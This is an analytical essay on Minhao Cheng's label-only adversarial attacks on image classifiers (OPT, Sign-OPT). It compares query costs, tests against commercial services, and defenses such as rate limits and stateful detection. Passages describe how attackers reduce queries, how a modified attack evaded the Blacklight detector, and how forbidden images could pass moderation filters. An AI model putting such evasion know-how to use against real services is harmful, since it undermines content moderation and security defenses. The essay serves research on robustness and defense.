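# Minhao Cheng's argument that models can be attacked through their labels alone

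## What did Cheng claim about models that reveal only a label?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, though a person would see no relevant difference. Li, Cheng and colleagues show one in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), where a classifier labels a photograph of a bagel a piano after a change too faint for a person to notice. They date the discovery of adversarial examples to papers from 2013 and 2014. Much of the research since then concerns how much an attacker has to know about a model to find such an input, and therefore how much keeping the model's workings private protects it.

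Minhao Cheng is a machine learning researcher who earned a doctorate in computer science at UCLA in 2021. Penn State's directory page *Minhao Cheng* lists him as an assistant professor. While at UCLA, he led two papers on the least informed kind of attacker, who can send inputs to a model and see only the label it returns. Cheng and his co-authors argue that this attacker can still find adversarial examples, and with far fewer attempts than earlier methods needed. Their argument does not by itself show that secrecy gives a model no real protection.

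### What the attacker can see

A typical image classifier computes a score for every category it knows and returns the category with the highest score as its label. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and weights and can use them to calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the correct label less likely. The attacker can then follow the gradient step by step until the model mislabels the image. In a score-based attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights but can send in images and read the scores. The attacker can still estimate the gradient by altering an image slightly and seeing which scores change. In a decision-only attack, which many papers call "hard-label" or "decision-based", the attacker sees only the winning label. Li and colleagues also mention gray-box cases, where the attacker has partial access, for instance to the classifier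 but not to the separate detector that screens for adversarial inputs.

An attacker who sees only labels usually can't tell whether a small change to an image has helped. Suppose a classifier gives "bagel" a score of 93%, and a small change lowers it to 92.8%. A score-based attacker knows to continue in the same direction, but a decision-only attacker sees "bagel" both times. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain the problem in terms of optimization in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack*. Standard white-box attacks minimize a loss that varies continuously with the scores. When labels replace the scores, the loss becomes a step function that jumps only at the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's label changes. The loss is flat everywhere else, so an attacker can't reduce it by following its slope.

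### Who had attacked models through their labels before

Several groups had worked on attacks through labels alone before Cheng. Such attacks are older than the current interest in neural networks. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, cite examples from 2004 to 2012, which work only against linear classifiers and some related types.

For neural networks, the main starting point is *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* by Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016). Their attacker can only observe the labels that a remote model assigns to chosen inputs. The attacker makes up inputs, collects the labels, trains a substitute model on them and runs an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute. Examples that fool the substitute often fool the original too, as they did for models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. Researchers call this a transfer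 attack. Papernot and colleagues also argued, as Cheng later would, that this setting is realistic because attackers "more often have access to labels than probabilities".

Brendel and colleagues named the category of decision-based attacks and stopped using a substitute model, doubting that Papernot's method would work as well on varied photographs as on handwritten digits. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and takes random steps along the decision boundary toward the original, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. At about the same time, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, devised attacks for three kinds of restricted access, including one where the model returns labels without scores. In that case, they approximate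 the missing score by adding random noise to an image many times and checking how consistently the model still returns the label they want.

So by the middle of 2018 nobody needed Cheng to establish that a decision-only attack on a neural network was possible.

### What the 2019 paper added

Cheng and his co-authors made the problem easier to optimize by searching for a direction rather than an adversarial image. For each direction θ in which the original image can be changed, they define g(θ) as the distance the image must move before its label changes. The label changes abruptly, but this distance usually varies continuously with θ, and an attacker can measure it using labels alone. The direction with the smallest g(θ) gives the adversarial example with the least distortion. The attacker can then look for that direction with any standard minimization method that requires only a function's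 values, not its gradient.

This also let them prove a limit on how many iterations the search needs, whereas earlier decision-only attacks had no guarantee of convergence. Their theorem assumes that the gradient of g does not change too abruptly and that errors in measuring g stay small. Under these assumptions, the number of iterations needed to bring the squared gradient of g, averaged over the run, down to δ² grows no faster than d/δ². Here d is the number of values in the input, about 268,000 for a 299-by-299-pixel color image.

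The guarantee is only that the attack will reach a direction from which small turns gain little, which may not be the direction with the nearest boundary. It is also stated in iterations, each of which takes many queries. Finally, it depends on a smoothness condition that a given model may not satisfy, and Cheng and his coauthors write only that g is "usually continuous".

### How the wording changed from 2018 to 2021

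Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) made stronger claims in the July 2018 preprint of *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* than in the published paper. In the preprint, they call the Boundary Attack "the only current approach", promise to make decision-only attacks "possible and query-efficient", and claim the first such attack with a guaranteed convergence rate. In the published version, they add a second current approach, by Ilyas and colleagues. They still promise to make the attacks efficient, but no longer to make them possible, and they drop the claim to be first while keeping the convergence theorem.

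Neither count includes the method of Papernot and colleagues, which Cheng's group discusses separately as a transfer attack, though it also needs only labels. Li and colleagues seem to give the fairest account of the order in the 2021 review, which puts Papernot's attack first among decision-based methods and the Boundary Attack after it.

Cheng and colleagues give the same motivation in both versions of the paper. "In many cases", they write, "real-world models will not provide probability outputs to users", so it is interesting to find out whether a model is vulnerable when only its final decision is visible. They answer this question with experiments on standard laboratory classifiers, and they name no deployed system that returns only a decision.

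Earlier researchers had given more specific examples. Ilyas and colleagues point to photo-tagging apps such as Google Photos, which attach labels without scores, and Brendel and colleagues point to face identification, autonomous cars and voice assistants. But the Amazon service that Papernot's group attacked and the Clarifai service that Brendel's group attacked did return scores, which the researchers discarded to simulate the harder case. "In many cases" is therefore probably accurate, but none of these authors measured how many models reveal only a label.

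The second paper, *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019), published at ICLR 2020, opens its abstract by calling decision-only access with a limited number of queries "the most practical problem setup for evaluating adversarial robustness" of a system with limited access. The emphasis has shifted from the attacker toward the tester. "Practical" now seems to mean both that real systems often answer this way and that an outsider can run the test, and the paper presents its attack as a tool for evaluating robustness. It gives no argument that this setup is the most practical. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020), also from UCLA, similarly describes the setting as the most challenging "yet the most practical one".

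Cheng repeated the phrase almost word for word in the abstract of his 2021 dissertation, *On the Robustness of Neural Network*, which covers three settings for attacks on image classifiers and concentrates on the label-only one. In the review from the same year, he and his co-authors Yao Li, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Thomas Lee put it even more mildly, writing that the attacker has access only to predicted labels "in many practical situations".

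The most urgent language comes from a blog post, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Sign-OPT* (2019). It closes with an appeal to researchers and security professionals to study the attack and "build safeguards against it", because people can use a more efficient attack more often and more widely. The post doesn't describe any safeguards. It uses "we" for the paper's six authors, two of whom worked at IBM Research, so the appeal comes from them and the lab, not from Cheng alone.

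### Three claims to keep apart

Discussion of this work can easily run together three claims of quite different strength:

- (a) An attacker can find adversarial examples for a model that returns only labels.
- (b) The attacker can do so at an affordable cost in queries.
- (c) Hiding a model's gradients or scores therefore gives no real security.

Cheng and his co-authors argue (a), and their experiments support it for the models they attacked. They also argue (b), but their evidence for it is a comparison with other attacks. The 2019 attack needs fewer queries than the Boundary Attack in most of their tests, and Sign-OPT reports needing five to ten times fewer than the leading attacks at the time. Whether an attacker could make that many queries in practice depends on what each one costs and how many the model's owner will tolerate, and neither paper gives a figure for either. Chen and Gu,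 however, judged previous decision-only attacks neither effective nor efficient enough when the limit on distortion applies to the largest change in any single input value (the L-infinity measure).

No sentence in the two papers or the dissertation's abstract states (c). The closest evidence in the 2019 paper comes from an experiment on gradient boosting decision trees, models built from many branching rules. These may have no gradient, so gradient-based attacks fail even for someone with full access to the model. Cheng and colleagues still found adversarial examples for them, but drew a conclusion about the robustness of tree-based models, not about secrecy as a defense.

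In the Sign-OPT paper, Cheng and colleagues mention in passing that another group's attack had got around many defenses that obscure gradients, but that attack was white-box. The blog post's call for safeguards suggests that its authors thought a label-only interface was insufficient by itself. These passages are consistent with (c) but don't state it, so (c) is best treated as an inference that readers draw from Cheng's work.

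Cheng's predecessors came closer than he did to saying that withholding scores leaves a model unprotected. Papernot and colleagues coined the term "gradient masking" for defenses that leave an attacker without useful gradients. They saw a general flaw in these defenses, which is that a defender may not publish the directions in which a model is sensitive, but "these directions can be discovered by other means". Brendel and colleagues call decision-based attacks "immune" to such defenses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that "machine learning systems remain vulnerable even with limited queries and information". The first two statements are about gradients. Only the third bears directly on withheld scores, and "vulnerable" is a weaker word than "unprotected".

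That difference matters because (c) does not follow from (a) and (b) alone. An obstacle that multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs provides partial security. With the 2018 methods of Ilyas and colleagues, removing the scores raised the median number of queries on the same classifier more than two-hundredfold. Defending (c) requires showing that the number of queries still needed is small compared with what real attackers can make and real services permit. Cheng's two papers contain no test on a deployed service.

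## How can labels alone guide an attack, and how many queries does it take?

Score-based attacks estimate a slope by finite differences, dividing the change in a score by the size of the change to the image. In the 2018 preprint, Cheng and colleagues explain that this fails with labels, which are "insensitive to small input perturbations". The estimate is zero almost everywhere, but if a tiny change crosses the decision boundary, the label jumps, and dividing that jump by the size of the change gives a huge number that depends mainly on that size.

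### From labels to a distance

Cheng's attacks therefore work with the distance g(θ) instead. To define it exactly, write x₀ for the original image, y₀ for its correct label and f for the classifier. Then

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀.

Dividing θ by its length, ‖θ‖, leaves only its direction, so λ is how far the image has moved. In a "targeted" attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label t and replaces the condition with f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) = t.

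An all-or-nothing label can produce a smooth quantity. If you stand in a dark room and measure the distance to the wall with a pole, turning slightly usually changes the distance only slightly, even though every point is either inside or outside the room. The exception is a corner that juts into the room, because a small turn can take the pole past it to a wall that may be much farther away. The function g can jump in the same way. Cheng and colleagues plot g for three classifiers with two-dimensional inputs, including a small neural network and a tree-based model, and find it continuous each time. These plots are only weak evidence about real image classifiers, whose inputs have thousands of dimensions.

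The simplest of their three classifiers gives a point the label 1 if ‖x‖² ≥ 0.4 and the label 0 otherwise, so its boundary is a circle around the origin with a radius of about 0.63. Suppose the original input is (0.2, 0), which has the label 0, and the attacker moves it straight up. After a distance λ, the squared norm is 0.04 + λ², which reaches 0.4 when λ = 0.6, so g is 0.6 in this direction.

The attacker doesn't know about the circle, so can't do this calculation, but can find the answer by binary search. Suppose the attacker knows that the label changes from 0 to 1 somewhere between distance 0 and distance 1. A query at 0.5 returns 0, so the boundary must lie between 0.5 and 1. A query at 0.75 returns 1, so the boundary must lie between 0.5 and 0.75. Each query halves the interval, and after seven queries it runs from 0.594 to 0.602, a width of less than 0.01.

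With a real image, the attacker must first find an interval that contains the boundary. Cheng and colleagues do this by moving outward in equal steps until the label changes. If the steps are too large, the search can skip over a thin region of wrong labels and find a more distant boundary instead. Later measurements are easier because each new direction differs only slightly from the last. The search can start at the previous distance and widen by 1% at a time until it has points on both sides of the boundary.

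### How OPT estimates the slope

The 2019 attack, OPT, starts by measuring g in 100 random directions and keeps the one with the shortest distance. To improve on it, the attacker adds a small random vector to θ, measures g again and computes

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ))/β · u,

where u is the random vector and β is 0.005. If the boundary is farther away in the new direction, this estimate points along u and the attacker turns the other way. If it is nearer, the attacker turns toward u.

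One random vector shows the slope along only one line through a space of thousands of dimensions, so the estimate is very noisy. Cheng and colleagues average the estimates from 20 vectors before each step, then try several step sizes. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the attack with one vector per step ended at an average distortion of 2.05 after about 9,800 queries. Using 20 vectors lowered the distortion to 1.01 but took about 126,000 queries.

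Most of the queries are spent measuring distances. Because β is so small, the two distances in the formula are almost equal, and the binary search has to continue until its error is smaller than the difference between them. In the 2020 paper, Cheng and colleagues say this takes tens of queries per measurement. With twenty measurements, each step takes several hundred queries, and an attack takes many steps.

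### How Sign-OPT replaces a measurement with one query

Sign-OPT, the 2020 attack, uses the same g but tests only whether a new direction is better or worse, not by how much. Each test takes a single query.

In the toy example, the attacker knows that the boundary is 0.6 away straight upward and considers tilting to 80° from the horizontal axis. OPT would run another binary search and find a distance of 0.57. Sign-OPT instead checks the label at the old distance, 0.6, in the new direction. That point is about (0.30, 0.59), with a squared norm of 0.44, so the label has flipped to 1. The boundary must therefore be closer than 0.6, which makes the new direction better. The same query at 100° gives a squared norm of 0.36, where the label is still 0, so that direction is worse. If the attacker keeps turning toward better directions, they end up facing along the horizontal axis, where the distance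 is 0.43, the smallest possible.

There are only two ways to turn in two dimensions but thousands in an image, so Sign-OPT tries Q random vectors at each step. It adds the vectors that made the distance longer, subtracts those that made it shorter, and steps in the direction opposite to the result. This works because each random vector has a part along the gradient of g and a part across it. Once the signs are applied, the parts along the gradient all point the same way and add up, while the parts across it tend to cancel.

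Other researchers reached similar results at about the same time. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) apply random changes to a point on the decision boundary and average them, reversing the ones that fail to fool the model. They prove that, in expectation, the direction of this average approaches that of the gradient of the model's hidden score as the changes shrink toward zero. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (2020) treats each better-or-worse answer as a noisy one-bit measurement of the gradient and recovers the gradient's direction from many of these bits.

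The estimate is still rough. Cheng and colleagues set Q to 200, and each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. If the random vectors are Gaussian, simple geometry implies that the sum of 200 votes points about 78° away from the true gradient, where 90° would give no useful direction. An estimate from 20 exact slope measurements is worse, at about 85°, and takes more queries. This is the main reason to expect Sign-OPT to need fewer queries than OPT.

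Cheng and colleagues chose 200 votes per step after trying other values on a few examples. Fewer votes slowed progress and more votes made each step use too many queries, though the attack converged to about the same distortion in each case. They also tried a variant, SVM-OPT, which searches for a single vector consistent with every vote. It performed about as well, so they left it out of their comparisons with other attacks.

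### What the convergence theorems promise

OPT's limit on iterations, d/δ² for an input with d values, accounts for the error left by binary search. Each extra query halves that error, so reducing it takes few queries. Cheng and colleagues also give a weaker limit, of order d²/δ³, for when g is continuous but has kinks.

The toy example shows that the theorem guarantees little about distortion. Even the worst direction, left along the horizontal axis, meets the theorem's condition, because small turns barely shorten the distance of 0.83 to the boundary. A real attack would be unlikely to stay there, however.

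The theorem for Sign-OPT promises less. After T iterations with Q votes each, it limits the expected size of g's gradient to the order of

√d/√T + d/√Q.

The theorem assumes that g is smooth, that its gradient never exceeds some value σ, and that the errors in the slope estimates are symmetric around a single peak. Running more iterations shrinks the first term of the bound but not the second, which doesn't contain T. For CIFAR-10 with Q = 200, the second term is about 217 before constants. In the proof, those constants include σ, so with these settings the theorem's limit on the gradient is looser than the one it assumed. Reducing d/√Q to 1 would take more than nine million votes per step. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about the attack as Cheng and colleagues ran it, and the evidence that Sign-OPT works in practice comes from experiments.

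HopSkipJumpAttack has a convergence theorem as well, but Chen and colleagues prove it for an attacker who has the true gradient.

### How many queries the attacks needed

Both papers test attacks on 100 random images at a time, using standard networks with no defense. The researchers ran these networks themselves, so they could make as many queries as they liked. The networks correctly classify 99.5% of MNIST images, 82.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of images from ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

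In the 2019 paper, Cheng and colleagues compare OPT mainly with the Boundary Attack. On CIFAR-10, OPT reached an average distortion of 0.145 with about 134,000 queries per image, and the Boundary Attack reached 0.150 with about 220,000. On ImageNet, OPT reached 3.11 with 237,000 queries, and the Boundary Attack reached 3.77 with 261,000. They conclude that OPT needs three to four times fewer queries for a similar or smaller distortion. This roughly fits their MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the Boundary Attack used less than twice as many queries as OPT. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack reached slightly lower distortion than OPT.

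Both attacks did far better than guessing directions at random. Even with 300,000 random directions per CIFAR-10 image, guessing succeeded within a distortion of 0.15 for only 10% of images.

They also ran targeted attacks on ImageNet, limiting how much any one value could change, and compared OPT with the label-only method of Ilyas and colleagues. With a limit of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, both methods always succeeded, but OPT averaged 167,000 queries and the other method 437,000. With a limit of 0.15, OPT succeeded on 90% of images and the other method on 50%.

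The 2020 paper shows a much larger improvement. All these attacks start from an image that the model already gets wrong and then reduce the distortion. Cheng and colleagues count an attack as successful if the distortion falls below 0.5 for CIFAR-10 or 3.0 for ImageNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, both limits correspond to a typical change of about two brightness levels out of 255. "Guessing Smart" in the table is a version of the Boundary Attack that favors certain kinds of random step. Cheng and colleagues removed the part that needs a substitute model.

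| Attack | CIFAR-10, 4,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 12,000 queries | ImageNet, 30,000 queries | ImageNet, 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.3% | 29.2% | 16.6% | 41.6% |
| Guessing Smart | 75% | 80% | 12% | 12% |
| OPT | 37% | 61% | 14% | 34% |
| Sign-OPT | 73% | 95% | 50% | 90% |

Sign-OPT brought the median distortion on ImageNet below 3.0 in just under 30,000 queries, while the other attacks needed more than 200,000. For targeted attacks on MNIST, Sign-OPT matched the distortion of a white-box attack in about 12,000 queries, while the others took more than 120,000. These cases support the claim of five to ten times fewer queries. The advantage disappears with very small budgets, since Guessing Smart was slightly ahead at 4,000 queries on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. OPT also did a little worse than the Boundary Attack on ImageNet by this measure, which is hard to reconcile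 with the 2019 paper's claim for it.

Li and colleagues repeated part of the comparison for their review, using 300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a different CIFAR-10 network. Sign-OPT again needed the fewest queries, followed by OPT and then the Boundary Attack. The repetition is useful but not independent, because Cheng co-authored the review.

Chen and colleagues tested OPT independently, and their results are less favorable to it. With 5,000 queries per image on ImageNet, OPT had a median distortion of 13.9, compared with 32.0 for the Boundary Attack. With 20,000 queries, the Boundary Attack had a lower median distortion than OPT (2.7 compared with 5.3), and HopSkipJumpAttack reached 0.84.

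Query counts from different papers don't compare well. HopSkipJumpAttack's 0.84 and Sign-OPT's 2.99 at 30,000 queries aren't good evidence that HopSkipJumpAttack needs fewer queries, because the two papers report very different distortions for the Boundary Attack. In the Sign-OPT paper, the Boundary Attack's distortion is still 17.4 after 30,000 queries, on a network of the same design. The reason for the gap isn't clear.

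The appendix to the Sign-OPT paper contains the only direct comparison of Sign-OPT with HopSkipJumpAttack, and it covers only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Cheng and colleagues found that the two attacks needed similar numbers of queries. HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and sometimes ended with less distortion. The large reduction in queries therefore seems to come more from one-query votes, which both attacks use, than from anything particular to Sign-OPT.

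### Did labels beat gradients?

In the 2020 paper, Sign-OPT's results look surprising beside those of a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner (C&W), which uses the model's gradient to look for the smallest change that causes an error. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT reached a distortion of 0.13 with 12,000 queries, against 0.25 for C&W. On ImageNet, it reached 1.21 with 160,000 queries, against 1.51 for C&W. C&W did better only on MNIST, with 0.88 against 1.09.

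If Sign-OPT finds a smaller change than C&W, then C&W hasn't found the smallest change available to a white-box attacker. Such a result can't mean that labels are more useful to an attacker than gradients, because a white-box attacker can see the labels too, and could run both attacks and keep whichever result has less distortion. Cheng and colleagues write in the 2019 paper that attacking with white-box access is "strictly easier".

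The C&W figure for CIFAR-10 is also questionable, because in the 2019 paper the same attack had an average distortion of 0.10 on a network with the same design and accuracy. C&W depends on a constant that balances the size of the change against the chance of an error. Cheng and colleagues searched for the best constant for each image in 2019, but they report no such search in 2020. In the 2019 paper, they also criticized Brendel and colleagues for using a single constant, which had made the Boundary Attack look as good as C&W.

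The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the tests used different random samples of images and the 2020 figures seem to be medians, although the table calls them averages. But a few difficult images usually pull an average above the median, so the use of medians probably doesn't explain why the later figure is two and a half times as high. Sign-OPT's 0.13 is close to the 2019 white-box baseline but doesn't beat it. Sign-OPT still needed thousands of queries per image to get that close with labels alone, whereas C&W can run on the attacker's own copy of the model.

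## Does withholding gradients and scores protect a deployed service?

Cheng and his co-authors attacked networks on their own machines, where queries cost nothing and nobody watched for attacks. A company that hides its model's scores can also charge for queries, limit their number and look for suspicious ones. The evidence on live services comes from other researchers, who have been testing them since 2016.

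### Tests on live services

The earliest tests used transfer attacks. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on them and returned only labels. When their substitute model started from 150 standard test images, MetaMind's classifier got 84% of the altered digits wrong. When it started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a trackpad, the figure was 79%, using 6,400 labeled inputs. The changes were large, since each pixel could move by up to 30% of its range.

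In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) needed labels for only 800 inputs to make models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96% and 89% of altered images. An attacker makes these queries once per model and can then alter any number of images, whereas Cheng's attacks need new queries for each image. But the researchers had trained the models through their own accounts, on data they had chosen. The tests show that an attacker can fool a model they can't inspect on someone else's server, but not that they can fool a company's own product.

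Clarifai sells ready-made image recognition models. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) describes a test in which the researchers sent Clarifai 200 images built to make their own networks see a chosen object. Clarifai mislabeled a large share of them. According to Ilyas and colleagues, however, only 18% of the images built with several networks at once transferred as intended. Building such images takes no queries to the target, so hiding scores doesn't prevent it.

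Brendel and colleagues attacked two Clarifai models, one for brands and one for celebrities, with a search that used only the models' decisions. They show five altered images for each model and give no success rate or query count. Most of the changes had a mean squared size between 0.001 and 0.01, at least ten thousand times larger than on standard ImageNet networks, and some left slightly visible noise. Ilyas and colleagues made Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers as a dog, but they used the confidence scores that Google returned, so their test can't show what hiding the scores would have achieved.

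The strongest evidence comes from a much more recent paper, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports attacks on four commercial image-labeling services using only the top label. The attack, DPAttack, minimizes the same distance g as Cheng's, but it considers only directions in which every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down. It chooses its starting direction based on patterns in the image instead of at random. The table gives results when each value could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The query counts are averages over successful attacks, and ADBA is an earlier attack of the same type.

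| Service | ADBA, success | ADBA, queries | DPAttack, success | DPAttack, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |

These attacks were untargeted, so any wrong top label counted as a success. That is a loose standard for a service with thousands of overlapping labels, because several can be right for the same photograph and a new top label isn't always a serious error. When Ilyas's group got Google's service to classify an image as a dog, it also returned "dog like mammal" and "snow" with high scores. Still, an attacker who only wants to disrupt the labels seems to need about twenty queries.

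Other groups have found commercial models harder to attack than their own. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) reports sending about 20,000 queries to Clarifai's celebrity recognizer, with the company's permission, and judges it more robust than the paper's own face recognition model. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) attacked a commercial detector of nudity and adult images with 200 test images. They needed a median change of 32 brightness levels out of 255, which is noticeable, whereas 8 had been enough on laboratory models.

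Debenedetti and colleagues think the difference comes from rounding. Real services expect ordinary image files, in which each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. OPT and Sign-OPT measure distances far more finely. If two slightly different directions produce the same file after rounding, the service gives both the same label, and the attacker learns nothing from comparing them. This is a reason to doubt that Cheng's published query counts would hold for a live service.

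### How later attacks reduced the cost

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) depart from Cheng's formulation in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*. They argue that it may be hard to find any direction from the original image that leads to an adversarial example, especially when the attacker wants one particular label. Their Tangent Attack improves HopSkipJumpAttack, which doesn't search for a direction, by using the geometry of the boundary to choose a better point to move to at each step.

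Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, combined Cheng's search for the best direction with a transfer attack. Their method, Prior-OPT, uses gradients from substitute models to help estimate the slope of g on the real model.

Xu, Shuyu Cheng (not Minhao Cheng) and colleagues (2025) changed the search itself in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. Their ARS-OPT uses Sign-OPT's votes but takes them at a point slightly ahead, in the direction the search has been moving. PARS-OPT adds information from substitute models. Xu and colleagues prove that if g is smooth and convex, an idealized version comes within about 1/T² of the smallest distance after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. A real network's g is unlikely to be convex, so the experiments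 matter more than the proof.

Xu and colleagues ran these attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images with equal query budgets. The table shows the average Euclidean distortion in untargeted attacks on two networks, Inception-v4 and Swin Transformer. In the "small space" version of ARS-OPT, the random vectors come from a space with far fewer dimensions than the image.

| Attack | Substitutes | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
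|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0 | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| Tangent Attack | 0 | 42.2 | 11.7 | 46.7 | 10.5 |
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 48.2 | 8.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| ARS-OPT | 0 | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| ARS-OPT, small space | 0 | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| Prior-OPT | 2 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| PARS-OPT | 2 | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

Sign-OPT compared well with the Tangent Attack at 10,000 queries, and the faster search alone made little difference on Inception-v4. Most of the improvement came from using substitute models or searching a smaller space. With two substitutes, PARS-OPT did about as well in 2,000 queries as Sign-OPT did in 8,000. An attacker can achieve this reduction only if the substitutes are similar enough to the target for their gradients to be useful.

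The benefit was larger on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19% of images, ARS-OPT on 31% and PARS-OPT with two substitutes on 79%. Xu and colleagues used a looser limit for counting an attack as successful. It works out at about 16 for an image the size of Inception-v4's input, whereas Cheng and colleagues used 3.0 for ImageNet.

Sign-OPT's 30,000 queries and DPAttack's twenty also aren't directly comparable, because DPAttack was allowed to change the image more. If every value in a 224-by-224-pixel color image moves by 0.05, the Euclidean distortion is about 19, more than six times Cheng's limit. Liu and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by testing DPAttack and HopSkipJumpAttack on the same network, ResNet-50, with the same limits of 0.05 per value and 1,000 queries. They report success on 97.5% of images for DPAttack and 20.5%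 for HopSkipJumpAttack. In Cheng's own tests, HopSkipJumpAttack had needed about as many queries as Sign-OPT.

### Limits, detection and noise

Attacks that use only a model's decisions need little information, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) says they need many highly similar queries, "often up to tens of thousands". Each query gives the service a chance to respond. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), which tries three such attacks on models that classify ballots, calls this kind of access the most limited "and hence the most practical", but that doesn't follow when an attack needs so many queries.

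The simplest response is to charge for queries or cap them. Ilyas and colleagues report that in 2018 Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, 30,000 queries would have cost about $66 for one altered image, which would deter a prankster but not a criminal with something to gain. Caps can be more restrictive. Debenedetti and colleagues note that Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day in 2023. At that rate, 30,000 queries would take about twelve days, and the 2.7 million that Ilyas's label-only method needed would take three years. But attackers can open more accounts, and an attack that takes twenty queries would never reach the cap.

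A service can also look for patterns in the queries that an attack sends. Researchers call this stateful detection because the service keeps a record of earlier queries. Blacklight, a well-known example, stores a fingerprint of each recent query and raises an alarm when too many match. Sign-OPT sends 200 nearly identical images at every step, so a detector like this should catch it.

Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight against six older decision-only attacks, including HopSkipJumpAttack. It caught five of them every time and the sixth 95% of the time, within a dozen queries on average. It also caught DPAttack in more than three-quarters of cases. The researchers then modified DPAttack, and Blacklight caught none of the modified attacks. This result covers only one detector with one group of settings, which defenders can change. Even undetected, the modified attack succeeded on only about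 43% of images within 100 queries. Detection therefore seems to work against attackers who use published methods unchanged, and much less well against those who adapt them.

Adding noise to the answers is the least tested of these defenses. Brendel and colleagues argue that randomness in a model severely disrupts attacks that estimate gradients from scores, and they expect decision-only attacks to cope better, but they ran no experiment on this. The result would probably be mixed for Cheng's attacks. Sign-OPT adds up 200 votes, so a few wrong answers would do limited harm. But in a binary search, one wrong answer sends the attacker into the wrong half of the interval, and the attacker would have to repeat queries to guard against this. Noise strong enough to hinder the attacks would also give honest customers wrong labels.

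### Which queries should count?

Debenedetti and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that research on decision-only attacks has been minimizing the wrong number. Suppose someone wants to get a forbidden image past a social media filter. Uploading a harmless picture costs almost nothing, but each upload that the filter flags may bring the account closer to suspension. They propose measuring the cost of an attack as

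Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

By this measure, Cheng's attacks look inefficient. On a ResNet-50 network, Sign-OPT needed a median of 2,873 queries to reach a distortion of 10, and 1,528 of them would be flagged because they returned the label the attacker was trying to escape. OPT needed 9,731, of which 4,975 would be flagged. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations. An attacker who abandoned each account at that point would use about 220 accounts to attack one image with Sign-OPT.

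Counting flagged queries also changes which attack is best. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to replace flagged queries with harmless ones. About half of Sign-OPT's one-query votes land on the flagged side of the boundary, and there is no easy way to avoid this. OPT was slow because it measured full distances, but those measurements can be made with very few flagged queries. The redesigned OPT needed 686 flagged queries, fewer than the original versions of Sign-OPT or HopSkipJumpAttack.

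They support this with a theorem that gives upper limits on the number of flagged queries over T iterations. The limit grows as T²/d for the redesigned OPT and as T²d for Sign-OPT, where d is the number of values in the image. The ratio between these is d², or more than twenty billion for an ImageNet photograph, but the measured advantage was about twofold. The ratio is a poor guide to real attacks because both expressions are upper limits and the one for Sign-OPT comes from Cheng's very loose convergence theorem.

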